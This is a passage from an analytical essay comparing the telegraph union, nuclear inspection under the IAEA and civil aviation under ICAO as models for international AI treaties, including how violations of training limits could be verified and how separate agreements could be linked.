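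Britain and the United States are also evidence that countries could connect without joining the union. A private cable linked Britain to France from 1851, twenty years before Britain became a member, and the first lasting Atlantic cable opened in 1866. However, these cases do not show what would have happened without the union, because outsiders shared some of its benefit. A telegram from London to Vienna, for example, crossed the lines of members that had already agreed on rates and procedures.

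A better test would compare traffic between pairs of countries over the same years:

estimated effect = growth between pairs that joined − growth between pairs that did not

If traffic rose by 80 per cent where both countries had joined and by 60 per cent elsewhere, membership might explain the difference of 20 percentage points. Even this comparison could mislead, because a government that expected its foreign traffic to grow had more reason to join.

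Choosing to study ITU also introduces a bias, since people write about it partly because it still exists. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni has found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have ceased to exist. Someone who studies only the surviving organisations cannot tell which features helped them survive.

Suppose that 36 of 40 organisations give each member one vote and the other four do not. If a quarter of each group survives, nine of the ten survivors will have equal votes. A historian who studied only those ten might recommend equal voting to anyone founding a new body, although it had no effect on survival.

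Telecommunications agreements that failed are a useful check on lessons drawn from those that succeeded. In 1936 governments meeting in Geneva signed a convention against radio broadcasts that incited war or revolt in other countries. Germany, Italy and Japan stayed out. The convention covered the same technology as the successful radio treaties and involved many of the same governments, but it required them to give up using radio as a weapon.

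ITU has survived, but the original system has not survived intact. Mansouri's *Money, magic, and machines* describes how states with 93 per cent of the world's telecommunications markets committed to liberalisation in the 1990s under World Trade Organization rules. In much of the world, the national monopolies that had founded the union lost their protection, and ITU continued without them. That was an impressive adaptation, but it makes it harder to say that any particular feature of the 1865 system was essential.

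The postal union of 1874 offers some support for the design. It also had equal votes, periodic congresses and a small office in Berne, and it too has lasted. But its founders knew the telegraph union well and faced a similar problem, so it is only partly independent evidence.

The evidence is better for some individual features of the union than for the union as a whole. The US Senate's quick response to the withdrawn invitation of 1911 is more persuasive than a comparison with a hypothetical world without the union, although a change in Congress contributed to that response. The union's design probably helped, but how much is unknown, and it would be a mistake to base an AI treaty on the assumption that it was decisive.

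### Does AI meet the same conditions?

The design worked best when a party needed the others to get what it wanted. It also helped that others soon noticed a breach and that the harm ended when the breach did.

The example of Mars shows why the first condition matters. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra argue that failing to agree on technical standards usually means inefficiency on Earth but could be fatal on Mars, so even fierce competitors would cooperate there. Greater danger makes cooperation more valuable but not always easier, which weakens the similar argument some people make that states will have to agree on AI because the danger is great. A Mars settlement that ignored the common port would put its own people at risk first, whereas an AI developer that ignored a limit on training might gain a lead while much of the risk fell on everyone else.

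Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, offer a way to match an institution to its problem. Informal arrangements and non-binding rules suit agreements that the parties have reason to keep once made. Governments tend to want binding duties and stronger oversight when violations are likely or hard to detect. By this test, a body like the early telegraph union would be suited to setting a common format for AI agents but not to limiting dangerous training.

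They nevertheless recommend starting with an informal organisation for AI as a whole, because governments do not yet agree on enough to accept anything stronger. It could become more formal later, as the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gave way to the World Trade Organization in 1995. That pace was reasonable for lowering tariffs, but at that speed a limit on AI training agreed informally today would not become binding until the 2070s.

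The best argument for the telecommunications model is that AI is becoming more of a network. As agents buy, sell and negotiate with one another, developers will have more to lose from being excluded from the network, and the methods used to govern telecommunications will cover more of what governments want to regulate. That may well happen, but it would not help with dangerous models that people run privately.

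### Can governments take only the useful features?

Some features of early telecommunications governance are easy to borrow separately. A government can publish a register of data centres without copying the Berne Bureau, or keep detailed rules in an annex without copying the telegraph tariff.

Other features depended on each other, such as majority voting and each member's right to refuse a new rule. An AI body that limited training could not let members refuse its limits. But if it removed that right and still gave every country an equal vote, countries with no frontier developers could impose limits on the two or three that have them, and those few would probably not join.

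Cihon and colleagues describe a similar choice between breadth and depth. A central AI body would probably have to limit its membership to keep its rules strict, or accept weak rules to attract everyone. They also note that large negotiations can be much slower. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. The later talks also covered harder subjects, so the number of countries does not fully explain the difference.

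The ITU, the union's successor, has kept to the easier side of this choice. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that governments at the ITU's November 2026 conference in Doha agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support AI standards and help developing countries build skills. None of these commitments would restrict what a frontier developer may train. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the results.

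Before the conference, members disagreed about whether to reopen ITU's telecommunications treaty. When they last tried to revise it, in Dubai in 2012, 89 states signed and 55 did not, largely because of provisions that touched on the internet. The Internet Society, a non-profit that defends the way the internet is currently run, opposed another attempt for that reason, according to CircleID. ITU can still bring nearly every government together, but its members divide much as they do elsewhere once the subject moves from connecting networks to controlling them.

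### Nuclear inspection

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, try to detect secret diversion of nuclear material to weapons early enough for other governments to react. The telegraph union never had this problem. For separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. It considered how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon when it set that deadline. This need for timely detection is the strongest reason to study the IAEA for AI, since a limit on training also depends on detecting a violation before the violator has the model it wants.

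The International Atomic Energy Agency's record needs the same scrutiny as the telegraph union's. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. Inspections probably helped limit the spread, but so did alliances, American and Soviet pressure, and the cost of a weapons programme. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and governments gave them broader powers afterwards.

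Many of the 43 studies that Hatz reviews question whether an "IAEA for AI" would work. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead the research, progress is too fast for any agency to keep up with, and governments lack the shared view of the danger that they had after Hiroshima. But one study argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

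The main weakness of the comparison is that AI models, unlike plutonium, can be copied. Inspectors who account for all the plutonium know that none of it has been used in a bomb. Accounting for every chip in a country would not give them the same assurance about copied models.

A limit on frontier AI would also be politically difficult because it would have to bind those in the lead first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and most inspections take place in countries that promised not to build any. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is a better model. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it and let each other's inspectors watch, although the United States left the treaty in 2019.

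In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the plan failed. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. China could object for the same reason to an AI agreement that froze development while American companies were ahead.

### Civil aviation

Unlike nuclear weapons, aviation resembles AI in that private companies compete in it, nearly every country uses it, and customers want the product. Even so, governments have agreed on common safety standards and let ICAO audit how well they supervise their airlines. Research led by Arnold Barnett of MIT estimates that a passenger's risk of death fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and training account for much of this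 drop, but common rules helped to spread them.

Like Trager and colleagues, Ho and colleagues use aviation as a model for import bans on AI from uncertified countries. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, because ICAO audits governments but leaves the bans to national authorities. If anything, this makes aviation a more useful model for AI, since an international body could publish its findings while each government decided which countries' AI to admit.

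Accident investigation may be the part of aviation most worth copying. Under ICAO's rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built may send representatives. The inquiry is meant to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame. A similar rule for AI would let the country harmed, the developer's government and the country with the data centre examine the same records, so each would have less reason to distrust the findings.

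Aviation's main weakness as a model for AI is that engineers made flying safe by studying crashes that killed thousands of people. Airlines also want to avoid crashes and need permission to land abroad, which gives them more reason to comply with international rules than many AI developers would have. The international aviation agreement also excludes military aircraft.

Bolder plans for aviation failed. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews proposals to put air forces and atomic energy under international control. By 1945 the proposal for a world air force had been reduced to a promise that UN members would make national forces available by special agreement, and no such agreement has ever been concluded. Civil aviation and atomic energy later came under more modest oversight.

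Chesterman also sees no appetite for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and notes that the digital agreement UN members adopted in 2024 did not mention an agency. Support for slowing AI development has grown since then, but it has not yet led to the appointment of inspectors. The history of aviation is somewhat encouraging for people who want a modest body soon, but less so for those who want international control of the technology itself.

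### Would a combination work?

Several proposals in Hatz's review combine parts of different institutions instead of copying one. Governments could use telecommunications as the model for agent formats, aviation for incident investigations and the supervision of companies, and nuclear arms control for chips and large training runs. This answers part of the objection to borrowing features selectively, because each part would do a job similar to its original one.

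Separate treaties work less well when a single task depends on several parts at once. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of knowing where the relevant chips are and an 80 per cent chance of recognising a prohibited run on them, and governments have a 70 per cent chance of agreeing to stop it in time. If these chances are independent, the probability of stopping a violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, even though each part could look adequate in its own treaty.

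Separate agreements also let governments choose the least burdensome ones. Cihon and colleagues call this forum shopping and note that powerful states are best at it. A government could join the agreement on formats and send experts to the safety commission but refuse inspections, and still tell its public that it was a leader in international AI governance.

Members could prevent this by linking the agreements, for example by selling advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections. That would give the inspection agreement some of the force that the telegraph union got from its network. Linking the agreements would also make every negotiation harder, since a dispute about inspectors could hold up the sale of chips. Formats and accident reports would be better kept separate, so that countries could keep cooperating on them even if talks on training limits failed.
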